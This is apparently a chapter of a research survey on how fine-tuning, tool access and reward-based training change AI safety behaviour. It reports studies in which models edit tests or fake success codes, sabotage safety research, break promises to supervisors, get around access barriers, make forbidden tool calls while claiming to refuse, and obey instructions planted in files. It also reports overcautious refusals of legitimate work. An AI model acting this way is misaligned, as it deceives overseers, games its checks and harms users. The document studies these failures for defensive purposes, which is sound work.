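Recorded agent tasks are another kind of harmless data. They show a model completing requests and seldom include any that it should refuse. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, trained several assistants on such records, some to use websites and some to complete tasks by writing code. They then tested the models on ordinary tasks and on harmful ones, such as spreading misinformation or deleting important system files.

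| Model and job | Ordinary tasks completed | Harmful tasks carried out | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, web | 2.4% → 22.4% | 23.8% → 61.9% | 31.7% → 7.9% |
| GLM-4 9B, web | 5.5% → 17.0% | 27.0% → 54.0% | 3.2% → 4.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, web | 3.0% → 7.3% | 14.3% → 57.1% | 3.2% → 12.7% |
| GLM-4 9B, code | 22.6% → 72.6% | 63.3% → 72.4% | 13.7% → 1.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, code | 70.2% → 85.5% | 58.3% → 86.0% | 6.0% → 3.1% |
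| GPT-4o mini, code | 41.1% → 70.2% | 30.1% → 42.0% | 40.1% → 37.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, code | 50.8% → 83.9% | 50.2% → 77.8% | 19.9% → 3.2% |

Every model carried out more harmful tasks after training, but fewer refusals were only part of the reason. GLM-4 and Qwen refused slightly more harmful web tasks after training, yet the share they carried out doubled for GLM-4 and quadrupled for Qwen. Before training, they probably failed at harmful tasks because they could barely use a browser, and training removed that obstacle. The web test had only 63 harmful tasks, so GLM-4's rise in refusals amounts to a single task.

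Where refusals did decline, the first words of the reply again mattered. Before training, all of Llama's refusals in the web test began with "I cannot". Afterwards, the model gave much more probability to words that begin a task. Hahm and colleagues therefore tried starting every reply with "I can't". Without the added words, the Llama web agent carried out 76.2% of harmful tasks and refused none. With them, it refused every harmful task, but its success on ordinary tasks fell from 22.4% to 10.3%. The results were worse for the coding agent, which still carried out 48.1% of harmful tasks, down from 63.4%, while its success on ordinary tasks fell from 84.3% to 46.8%.

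The researchers then had a language model propose other opening phrases, tested each on a few harmless and harmful tasks, and kept the best. These phrases raised refusals by an average of 68.3 percentage points for web tasks and 44.6 for coding tasks, while success on ordinary tasks fell by only 1.8 points. The Llama web agent refused 79.4% of harmful tasks with an opening phrase, but only 14.3% when a phrase optimised in the same way was added to the end of the user's prompt. Even with the best opening phrase, Llama refused only 35.6% of harmful coding tasks. The researchers chose the phrases using tasks from the same tests they later used for scoring, though not the same individual tasks, so the method may work less well on unfamiliar kinds of harm.

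### Emergent misalignment

An assistant that has lost its refusals gives harmful answers when someone makes a harmful request. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad answer suggests harmful ideas even in reply to innocent questions.

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw the answer didn't mention. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. But when the researchers asked it questions unrelated to code, it sometimes answered that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology or gave illegal advice. About 20% of its answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The rate was about 50% for the newer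 GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

Betley and colleagues compared the insecure-code model with three others. One was trained on secure code and did not become broadly misaligned. Another was trained to comply with harmful requests, and it did so without showing the same hostility elsewhere. The insecure-code model showed that hostility but usually still refused openly harmful requests. The third was trained on the same insecure code, but the users in its training data asked for it, for example to teach a class on security. It did not become broadly misaligned either.

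Fine-tuning on data other than code can also cause misalignment. In another experiment, the training examples were lists of numbers from a model that the researchers had told to be evil, and the lists often contained numbers such as 666 and 911. The misalignment was strongest when the test questions had the same format as the training data. The insecure-code model also gave more misaligned answers when asked to respond in the form of Python code.

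*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* describes a survey in which experts failed to predict this result. In the paper's experiments, a model could learn to give bad answers on only one subject, but being bad in general was a more stable and efficient way to fit the same data, which may explain why the change spreads.

### A change of character or a shared trigger?

Betley and colleagues' comparison with requested code suggests that the apparent intention behind an answer matters, which fits the persona selection model. In the earlier invented example, one bad answer that nobody requested raised the probability of a careless expert from 10% to 85%. If the user had asked for a bad answer, and careful and careless experts were each 90% likely to give one, the probability would stay at 10%.

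Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested this explanation on a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5. Before any fine-tuning, Nadaf gave the model the same answers with the speaker described as either reckless or careful, and recorded how its activations differed. This gave a small set of directions that seem to represent the speaker's character. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the character directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

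This is good evidence that the directions are involved, but the treated model also stopped giving the bad advice it was training on. Removing the directions may have left it unable to represent any bad adviser, so that it had no bad behavior to generalize. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results in four open models. Strengthening individual features, such as ones related to sarcasm or deception, raised misalignment to as much as 62%, and adjusting them in misaligned models brought it back almost to normal.

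Another possible explanation, which doesn't involve a character, is that fine-tuning ties the bad behaviour to the template used for every request. This template includes markers that show where each speaker's turn begins and often a standard opening instruction. Because these tokens appear in every training example, the model could learn to associate them with the bad behaviour, which would then appear in any other conversation that uses the same template.

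Asking the same questions in a different chat format would help to separate the two explanations. If the behaviour depends on the shared tokens, the new format should remove most of it, whereas a change of character should persist. Researchers could also restore the original model's activations at the shared tokens only and see whether the misalignment disappears. A third test would keep the format and answers the same and change only the apparent intention behind the answers. This should make a large difference if the model's character has changed, but none if the shared tokens alone are responsible.

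The evidence from this third test is mixed. Betley and colleagues found a large difference between unrequested and requested insecure code in GPT-4o. Nadaf did not find it in the smaller Qwen model, which gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on unrequested insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% of the time after training on requested insecure code. Nadaf also measured how strongly the first training step pushed the model towards misaligned answers. Unrequested insecure code pushed it about 7% more strongly than requested code, but ordinary, harmless conversation pushed it more strongly than either once Nadaf adjusted for step size. Most of the push in this model therefore came from something the training texts had in common. Nadaf did not identify it, but shared wrapping is one candidate.

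Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the effect is a predictable result of similarity to the training data. They used the model's activations before fine-tuning to measure how far each of 822 questions was from the fine-tuning data. Across 12 combinations of model and data, closer questions drew more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Rewriting training data from advice into code, or the reverse, roughly halved the misalignment, even though the content was the same. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that activations from before fine-tuning predict which questions will draw misaligned answers.

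Li and colleagues regard this as evidence against an evil character. When they told models to be evil, distance from the fine-tuning data did not predict harmfulness in the same way. The comparison is less clear than it looks from their average, because the correlation between distance and harmfulness in models told to be evil ranged from −0.66 in one model to +0.69 in another. A model following an order to be evil is also a poor substitute for one that has learned a bad character from examples, since the learned character might appear only in some situations.

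The effect of random tokens is harder to explain by character. When Li and colleagues added one or a few random tokens to the end of a question, the harmfulness of the answers varied by an average spread of 51 to 74 points on a 100-point scale. A character should not depend on a few meaningless tokens. Plausibly, fine-tuning does teach the model a bad character, but superficial features of the prompt, perhaps including the wrapping, affect whether that character appears.

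### How much misalignment is there?

The best-known figure, 20%, comes from eight questions that the researchers selected. Nadaf notes that the rate was 6% on 48 questions the researchers had fixed in advance. The effect is still real at 6%, since the original model gave no such answers to the selected questions, but 20% overstates how often an average question would produce one.

Most studies also have another language model score the answers, and it can confuse different kinds of failure. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* describes tests of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model after training on ordinary data, such as customer service conversations and fantasy stories. With the usual instructions, the scoring model found emergent misalignment in several cases. But many of these answers had a different problem. The model trained on stories answered serious questions in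 the style of a story, and a model trained to write database queries answered with queries. With stricter instructions, the scoring model found only traces of misalignment. One of the researchers behind the original experiment replied that such errors matter more for comparing the strength of the effect between models than for showing that it exists.

Li and colleagues checked their scoring model against human ratings of 200 answers and found a correlation of 0.60, which is adequate for identifying a broad trend but not small differences. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) more broadly criticise research that describes models in human terms, including studies of emergent misalignment. They argue that vague concepts and weak experimental designs lead people to read too much into models' behaviour.

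### Inoculation prompting and other remedies

If an assistant changes because its training examples show bad behaviour that nobody requested, developers can reword the training prompts to request it, a method called inoculation prompting. Suppose a company's coding examples include solutions that pass the supplied tests but fail on anything else. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) adds an instruction to each training prompt asking for such a solution, and leaves the instruction out when people use the model. The model can then learn the useful parts of the examples without learning to cheat when nobody has asked it to. The researchers expect an instruction to work better the more reliably it produces the bad behaviour before training, so developers can test several beforehand and keep the one that does so most reliably.

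Another paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), applied the method to the insecure-code data. Instructions that mentioned malice almost completely prevented emergent misalignment, while instructions that mentioned being evil worked somewhat less well. But the unwanted behaviour was still fairly easy to bring back, and even the instruction "You write secure code" could do it.

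Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that this is a general problem. They tested inoculation prompting and two simpler remedies: mixing the bad examples with good ones, and training on good examples afterwards. All three reduced or eliminated misaligned answers to the usual questions, but the misaligned answers came back when the researchers added a reminder of the training data to the prompt.

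In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes. A fifth of them were for fish dishes, all of which contained a poisonous ingredient. The model then gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user was bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user was bored on a road trip. In another test, 20% of the training data was insecure code and the rest was ordinary helpful conversation. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the usual questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 22.3% of the time when the prompt asked for its answer as a piece of Python text. Further training on as many as 10,000 good conversations did not fully remove this kind of trigger.

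The comparison with requested insecure code has the same weakness. GPT-4.1 models trained on that code gave misaligned answers when the prompt mentioned an educational purpose, which the original study had not detected. In models trained with inoculation prompting, instructions that resembled the inoculation prompt could trigger misaligned answers, even when those instructions were harmless or meant the opposite.

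Dubiński and colleagues still consider the remedies useful because they make misaligned answers rarer even when a trigger is present. Inoculation prompting left fewer triggered failures when the model trained on its own answers or when the examples included written reasoning. This is encouraging for AI companies, whose training often has both features. Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in training its own models.

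Newer versions of inoculation are meant to narrow what triggers the unwanted behaviour. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) adds the inoculation prompt only to examples that contain that behaviour. The clean examples get varied prompts, including neutral ones and ones that ask for the opposite, so that the model learns not to treat every similar instruction as a cue. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) replaces the prompt with a small set of added weights that already produce the bad behaviour. Developers attach these weights and keep them fixed during training, so that the rest of the model is under less pressure to learn the behaviour, and then remove them. The basic version strongly suppresses the unwanted behaviour, but the model also retains less of what the developers wanted it to learn than it does with an inoculation prompt.

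## Chat assistants used as agents

A developer can also give an assistant a new job without fine-tuning it, by connecting it to tools. The weights stay the same, so the assistant keeps whatever it learned about refusing. But it learned to refuse in chat, where the harmful part of an answer is its text, so writing "I can't help with that" and stopping is enough to withhold it.

An agent can write a refusal and a harmful tool call in the same reply. Software runs the call regardless of the text, so the agent has to leave out the call to prevent the action. Chat training teaches models to write refusals but usually includes no tool calls, so whether a model also learns to withhold harmful calls depends on how the training generalises. In the chat models that Qi and colleagues studied, safety training mostly changed how replies begin. A reply that consists of a function name and its inputs begins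 differently, so the training may not affect it in the same way.

### The same requests with and without tools

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, measured how often refusals carry over from chat to tool use. They wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, health care, education and law, half of them harmful. Each request came in three versions: a chat message with no tools, a message with tools available, and a message with both tools and jailbreak-style pressure. Each version included 384 harmful requests.

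Each field had five tools, such as one that retrieves patient records and one that changes a student's grade. The researchers defined a forbidden action for each of the 20 tools, and a short program checked every call for it. For example, the program flagged calls that requested protected health data or entered "skip_approval" in an approval field. It also flagged 1.4% to 3.4% of runs on benign requests. No tool ran, so the study measured what the models attempted.

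The main measure, conditioned divergence, counts only requests that the model refused in chat:

D = (refused in chat, but unsafe call with tools) / (refused in chat)

Qwen3-14B refused about 289 of the 384 requests in chat. With tools, it made an unsafe call for about 150 of those 289, so D was 52%. The table gives the results for all five models. Its last column, derived from the paper's overall rates, covers the requests that each model had not refused in chat.

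| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call, requests refused in chat | Unsafe call, other requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

Refusals in chat partly carry over to tool use, which is why the last two columns differ. Every model was less likely to make an unsafe call for a request it had refused in chat, though for Qwen the difference was only ten percentage points. A model's overall refusal rate in chat is a poor guide to its divergence, since Qwen and Llama refused about equally often but Qwen's divergence was more than twice as high.

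Command R called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It also used tools for only 40% of benign requests, compared with 83% for Llama. Its low rate on harmful requests therefore seems to reflect a general tendency to avoid tools rather than an ability to identify unsafe calls.

Sometimes the same reply contained both a refusal and the forbidden call. In one run, a user claiming to be a company's general counsel asked Gemma for a restricted legal file. Gemma declined and described the call it would have made as a simulation that it would not execute. But the reply contained a working call for the file, with privileged material included.

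A safety reminder in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) helped some models much more than others. Compared with a neutral prompt, it cut the divergence from 25% to 3% for Gemma, from 37% to 11% for Llama and from 63% to 39% for Qwen, but only from 25% to 23% for Mistral. Jailbreak-style pressure raised the divergence for only two of the five models, to 66% for Qwen and 35% for Mistral.

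Gupta and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the comparison. The versions with tools also told the model to use particular tools, while the chat versions did not mention any, so some of the gap may come from the wording. A stricter test would use identical prompts with and without tools available.

### The refusal signal when tools are present

Gupta and colleagues also looked for the refusal direction, the pattern in a model's activations that goes with refusing. In four of the five models, the signal along this direction was weaker when the model had tools. In all five, a weaker signal predicted an unsafe call. If we pick one run with an unsafe call and one without, the unsafe run has the weaker signal 76% to 86% of the time, depending on the model.

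The researchers then restored the signal to its strength in the matching chat prompt. This eliminated only 13% of the unsafe calls in Llama, 20% in Mistral, 24% in Qwen and 34% in Command R, which suggests that the weaker signal was not the whole cause. It eliminated 90% in Gemma, but almost always because the model stopped calling tools. Of the calls that the five models still made, 80% to 96% were unsafe.

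Strengthening the signal further was no better. At the highest setting that still gave Qwen coherent output, the rate of unsafe calls fell from 54% to 24%, but tool use on benign requests also fell from 66% to 48%. The direction seems to have more influence on whether a model acts than on which action it chooses.

The measured refusal directions may be wrong. Removing a refusal direction should make a model refuse less, but removing Qwen's raised its refusals from 78% to 94%. Only Command R's direction passed a standard check that removing it leaves harmless replies largely unchanged. A poorly measured direction would explain little of the gap even if refusal did control tool calls, so better measurements might explain more.

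The demands of the task may also matter. Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, suggest that agents treat refusing as a failure to complete the task. They propose tests in which a rule blocks the user's goal, such as a ban on flights when only a flight would meet the deadline. In a preliminary travel-planning experiment, agents broke more constraints when tasks were longer or tools were unreliable, though nobody had asked them to. Compounding error could produce the same result, so this is only weak evidence for their explanation.

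### Larger and newer models

In 2024, Kumar and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o as a browser agent and found that it complied with harmful requests more often than it did in chat. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) reports that attempts to elicit harmful behaviour succeeded 12% of the time in chat and 74% of the time in the browser, where the user asked directly. When people reworded the requests, the agent attempted 98 of 100 harmful behaviours.

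Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six much newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They looked for runs in which a model both refused and made a forbidden tool call, which avoids comparing two different prompts. Even when the system prompt told the models to check that every action was authorised, all six did both in some runs, 219 in total out of roughly 4,500. With a prompt that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 made a forbidden call in 211 (79%) of the 266 runs in which it refused. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 7% of the runs in which it refused.

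These figures may include runs in which the model acted first and refused afterwards, because Cartagena and Teixeira scored the text of the final message, which came after the tool calls. For example, the model may have fetched confidential records, recognised what they were and declined to share them. That is a milder failure than refusing and then acting anyway, but if the call had deleted the records, a late refusal would not have restored them.

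Their results also suggest that the wording of the requests is not the main problem. They wrote each request once with the tool's name and once with only the goal, and results differed significantly between the two versions for only one of the six models.

Claude's lead, like Command R's low divergence, came largely from using tools less. With a neutral prompt, Claude avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs, compared with 21% to 33% for the other models, but it made no tool calls in 74% of runs. In runs with at least one tool call, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time.

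An agent can also receive harmful instructions from sources other than its user. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (*CLAWSAFETY*, 2026) planted such instructions in the files, emails and web pages that agents read during legitimate work. The attacks succeeded 40% to 75% of the time, depending on the model. Running Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a different agent framework raised the attack success rate from 40.0% to 48.6%, so a result for a model in one product may not hold in another.

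Leading developers now test agents' actions as well as their words, and some recent models do much better on these tests than earlier ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in email, browsers and other workplace software, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol caused a misaligned outcome, such as a data leak or an unauthorised payment, in 18.8% of cases, compared with 3.4% for the newer GPT-6 Astra. A written policy on when to ask the user for approval lowered these rates to 8.0% and 3.0% respectively.

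In another test, when the agent met a barrier such as an "access denied" error, Sol tried to get around it 64% of the time and Astra 19%. OpenAI built this test after Astra's training had ended, so Astra could not have been trained on it. But OpenAI also reports that Astra sometimes uses privileged access without clear approval, or gives automated processes broader permissions than they need.

Newer models are not always more careful. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 (2026) reports that in coding tasks the model went beyond the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5 did. By contrast, Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (2026) reports that in cybersecurity tests with the company's coding agent, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones.

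Part of an assistant's safety may also come from the chat product rather than the model. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) reports that safety instructions in its chat website's system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests. A developer who builds an agent on the same model with a different system prompt may lose that improvement.

### Training on agent tasks

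If chat training doesn't cover tool calls well, developers can add examples that do. In *AgentAlign*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) started with 240 general sequences of actions, such as searching the web and then managing files. They assigned specific simulated tools to each step and had a language model write both harmful and harmless tasks that used the same sequence. A model trained on these tasks can't identify the harmful ones from the sequence alone, so it has to consider their purpose. The harmless examples also included legitimate but sensitive work, such as security testing.

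Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on 18,749 examples, including some general tool-use data. The examples showed refusals for harmful tasks and completed work for harmless ones. The researchers then tested the models on AgentHarm, which has 176 harmful tasks and 176 harmless counterparts.

| Model | Harmful tasks refused | Harmless tasks refused | Score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
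| Ministral 8B | 0.0% → 79.5% | 0.0% → 2.8% | 69.1% → 63.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 21.6% → 85.8% | 0.0% → 5.7% | 53.4% → 64.2% |
| Functionary Small 3.2 | 52.8% → 88.6% | 0.6% → 12.5% | 45.9% → 53.5% |

Training worked much better than an instruction to refuse harmful tasks, which raised the refusal rates only to 0.6%, 44.3% and 61.4%. However, training also increased false refusals, and Functionary then refused one harmless task in eight. The harmful tasks in AgentHarm are openly malicious, so the result doesn't show whether the models would be careful with a legitimate request.

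*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) examines how agents handle legitimate requests. In one of its 144 simulated tasks, a user asks for an increase in a patient's dose of a diabetes drug but does not give the amount. Refusing would not help the patient. Qwen 2.5 guessed a dose and overwrote the existing order. After safety training on tasks of this kind, it asked the user for the amount.

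All 19 open-weight models that Plaut tested tended to act at the first opportunity. In one set of ratings, they scored between 1.23 and 1.80 out of 3 for safety, while five GPT-5 models scored between 2.24 and 2.62. Plaut then trained four of the open models to prefer safer runs, and afterwards to prefer more helpful ones. To measure how much of the safety gain survived, let S(safe) be the safety score after safety training alone, S(help) the score after helpfulness training alone, and S(both) the score after safety training followed by helpfulness training:

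persistence = [S(both) − S(help)] / [S(safe) − S(help)]

For example, if the scores were 2.4 after safety training, 1.4 after helpfulness training and 2.24 after both, persistence would be 84%, which was also the actual average. This is surprising because harmless fine-tuning easily weakened refusals in other studies, including Hahm and colleagues' work on agents. Those studies measured refusals of harmful requests, whereas Plaut mostly measured care with legitimate ones. Careful behaviour may survive helpfulness training because it often helps the user too. Checking a patient's records before changing a dose, for example, is safer and more useful than guessing.

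Plaut has not ruled out a simpler explanation, that the helpfulness training was ineffective. The evidence comes from one training method, one set of tasks and models with at most 14 billion parameters. Even so, the result is a counterexample to the idea that later training always erases safety. The safety training that lasted was on agent tasks, so the result supports training a model for its intended use, but it gives no reason to expect chat refusals to carry over to agent tasks.

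However, across all of Plaut's training methods, models that became safer usually became less helpful, and changes in one score accounted for 77% of the variation in the other. Training for both at once did not avoid this trade-off, although the data included runs that were both safe and helpful. The trade-off is not inevitable, since GPT-5.1 scored well on both safety and helpfulness.

### Limits outside the model

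Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argue that training cannot make agents safe because the harm of an action depends on something the text does not show. The same command to delete user 7731's account is correct if an authorised person asked for it and harmful if the instruction came from a web page the agent was reading.

Let auth(a) be the authority that an action a uses, and A the authority that the user granted. The action stays within its limits if

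auth(a) ⊆ A

which means that everything it uses is included in the grant. Li and Zhao add two other conditions: the action must achieve what the user wants, and it must not follow an outsider's instructions or serve a malicious request.

Refusal rates cannot measure whether an agent stays within its authority. Suppose two agents tidy a folder as requested, one with a tool that can reach only that folder and the other with a tool that can reach the whole account. Neither refused a harmless request, so they get the same score, but the second used more authority than it needed. Li and Zhao cite a study of ordinary requests in which agents kept to the minimum authority from start to finish less than 15% of the time. Li and Zhao suggest that agents drift towards powerful tools because these often require fewer inputs.

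One proposed remedy is least privilege, an old computer security principle. The agent gets only the permissions its task needs, and separate software checks each tool call against a fixed list of those permissions before the call runs. The software can allow the call, narrow it or refer it to a person. Because the list is fixed, an attacker who persuades the model still has to get past the software.

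Cartagena and Teixeira tested software that blocked forbidden calls and removed personal data from the tools' replies. With a neutral prompt, it reduced the share of runs that exposed personal data by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. The models attempted forbidden calls about as often with the software as without it, although the experiment could have missed a modest change. In one run, Claude noted an attempt to manipulate it in its written reasoning but requested four secret credentials anyway, reasoning that the access controls would determine whether they were released. The software blocked the requests, but the same behaviour would be dangerous in a system without such controls.

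Li and Zhao go too far in concluding that training cannot instil safe action at all. Developers can put much of the missing information into the prompt, as OpenAI did with its approval policy, which more than halved Sol's rate of misaligned outcomes. Astra did better than Sol even without the policy, so a model can apparently learn to guess well what users would allow. But those guesses can still be wrong, and an attacker can write a false permission into a web page. Limits set outside the model are safer for actions that would be harmful or hard to undo.

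Those limits depend on how well the list of permissions is written. A company can easily cap refunds at $50, but it is hard to specify in advance what an agent is allowed to do when someone asks it to sort out their inbox. Li and Zhao list this as an open problem. A series of calls can also cause harm even if each one is within its limits. And permissions don't ensure good judgement. The agent that guessed the patient's dose was acting on a user's request to change it, so a permissions check alone would not have stopped the guess.

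## Models trained on graded tasks and used as everyday assistants

Permissions limit what an agent can do, but its judgement comes from training. Developers now do much of that training on tasks that a program or another model grades. People then use the model for tasks that nobody grades, such as planning a kitchen or talking through a software design.

A model trained on graded tasks can learn reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing what the task was meant to achieve. For example, it might edit the tests so that its code passes. It can also learn milder habits that raise its score, such as sounding sure that the work is finished.

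### How a habit outlasts its grader

In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at the same task, a grader scores them, and training makes the above-average attempts more likely. This strengthens everything in a successful attempt, including parts that had nothing to do with its success.

Suppose a model ends 20% of its coding attempts by declaring that everything works. It does this more often when the work has gone well, so 60% of the attempts with the declaration pass the tests, compared with 40% of the others. If training copies attempts in proportion to their scores, the Price equation from evolutionary biology gives the change in how common the habit is:

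Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z is 1 for an attempt with the declaration and 0 for one without, z̄ is the average of z, w is the score and w̄ is the average score. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive when attempts with the declaration tend to score higher. In this example it is 0.032 and the average score is 0.44, so one round raises the share of attempts with the declaration from 20% to 27%. If the pass rates stay the same, after ten rounds the model makes the declaration in 94% of attempts, including most of those that fail.

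*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) simulates this process with a standard training method. Traits became more common when they correlated with higher reward and less common when they correlated with lower reward, and these changes closely matched the Price equation. A trait that never appeared could not spread. Training can also strengthen a habit that has no effect on the score. In *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, two ways of doing a task earn the same reward, but training can exaggerate the model's initial preference for one of them.

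Once people use the model, its weights stay fixed and no grader scores its work, so nothing weakens the habit. A user can object to the habit, but the objection only changes the prompt.

Working out what the grader rewards can help a model on many kinds of task, while some habits help on only one. Suppose each success multiplies the odds of the behaviour behind it by 1.5, and training consists of 100 successes spread over 100 kinds of task. A trick that works on one kind of task gets one boost, but reasoning about the grader could get 100, and 35 would be enough to turn odds of one in a million into better than even. If all 100 successes came from one kind of task, the trick, which starts out more likely, would get just as many boosts and stay more likely.

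*Physics of RL* finds this pattern in a mathematical toy model, where enough variety in training can make reasoning about reward dominate, however unlikely it is at the start. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, gives a general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. But doing the task as intended also works across environments, so reasoning about the grader has an advantage only where it earns a higher score.

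### Planting beliefs about the grader

Whenever a grader rewards what users want, a model that seeks the grader's approval looks like one that serves its users. To tell the two apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues changed what models believed about graders (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on those beliefs.

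The researchers planted each belief by fine-tuning the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one set, OpenAI's automatic code grader scores Python code higher when it uses single quotation marks, while OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones. The researchers trained a second copy of the model on documents with these preferences reversed, then had both copies write code. The choice of quotation marks doesn't affect how a program runs, so a difference between the copies shows whether the model follows the grader or the leadership.

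The documents have to describe two authorities whose preferences conflict. In earlier trials they described only one authority's preference, and models assumed that other authorities shared it. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European Union law favoured a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership must agree, and adopted the style.

Let R be the rate at which a model makes a particular choice. The measure is

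gap = logit R(grader prefers it) − logit R(grader prefers the alternative)

where logit R = log [R / (1 − R)], and the rival authority always holds the opposite preference. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

Højmark and colleagues first checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They had trained one each to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right authority in most tests. The exception was the version trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four tests.

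They then applied it to four checkpoints (versions saved during training) of OpenAI's o3, from a training run aimed at improving the model's abilities, without safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided more with the grader when it conflicted with users, the leadership or EU law. Gaps between the other authorities changed much less. The shift toward the grader was clear in two of the four main tests, but the evidence from the other two was mixed.

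The researchers also tested honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and could then complete its coding task only by breaking the promise. A late checkpoint broke it 87% of the time when, according to the documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership wanted honesty. With the preferences reversed, it broke the promise 9% of the time. For an early checkpoint, the rates were 40% and 24%. Between the early and late checkpoints, the gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2 on the logit scale. A test in which models could falsify reports to regulators showed the same pattern.

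Models trained to cheat also became more sensitive to beliefs about the grader. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had used reinforcement learning to train versions of two open models that edited the tests for their code. On short Python tasks, planted beliefs about the grader shifted one style choice by 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and by 86 points in the version that cheated. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 to 15 points.

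The method is better at comparing models than at measuring how reward-seeking any one of them is. If the documents about the grader are more convincing than those about the leadership, every gap will be too large, but this can't explain a rise between checkpoints trained on the same documents. The model may also care more about an authority that the researchers left out, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models. The o3 results come from a single training run, mostly from short tasks, and from checkpoints taken before safety training, so they do not describe the o3 that people used.

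Finding no gap is also hard to interpret, because the planted beliefs might not have taken hold. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training method many times before they got reliable results. In a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on versions of Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning with checkable answers, and did not find the effect. Reinforcement learning may not have made Olmo a reward-seeker, or the method may have failed to detect that it had. Either way, it is not yet established that training on graded tasks caused the rise in o3.

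### When cheating spreads to other behaviour

A model that learns to pass graders may become reward-seeking. If it learns to cheat, it could also start behaving badly in ways unrelated to scores, much as GPT-4o did after fine-tuning on insecure code.

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) studied this at Anthropic in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, either in synthetic documents or in the prompt, and then trained it on real coding tasks from Anthropic's reinforcement learning. One way to cheat was to make a program exit with the code that signals success before any test could fail.

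When the model learned to use such tricks, its behaviour also worsened in unrelated tests. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers had it work on code for their own safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time, even though nobody had given it examples of sabotage to imitate.

Safety training with ordinary chat prompts made the model behave well in chat but not in agentic tasks. Three remedies worked better: preventing cheating, making safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable, a form of inoculation prompting. Inoculation prompting cut misalignment by 75% to 90%, even though the model still cheated more than 99% of the time.

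Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests why this remedy may help. If the instructions forbid cheating but the grader rewards it, a model that follows instructions scores lower than one that seeks reward, so training favours the reward-seeker. If the instructions allow cheating, a model that follows them can score just as well. The essay adds that reward-seeking is one of several motives that training could favour this way.

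In a later experiment, Anthropic trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 on a large and varied set of real reward hacks. The model then did whatever it expected to earn a high reward on the task, even if that was harmful or deceptive. But it seemed aligned when nothing in the context suggested it was being graded, and it showed no sign of the broad malice that MacDiarmid and colleagues had found. Learning to cheat therefore doesn't always give a model a bad character, though the two experiments differed in too many ways to show why their results differed.

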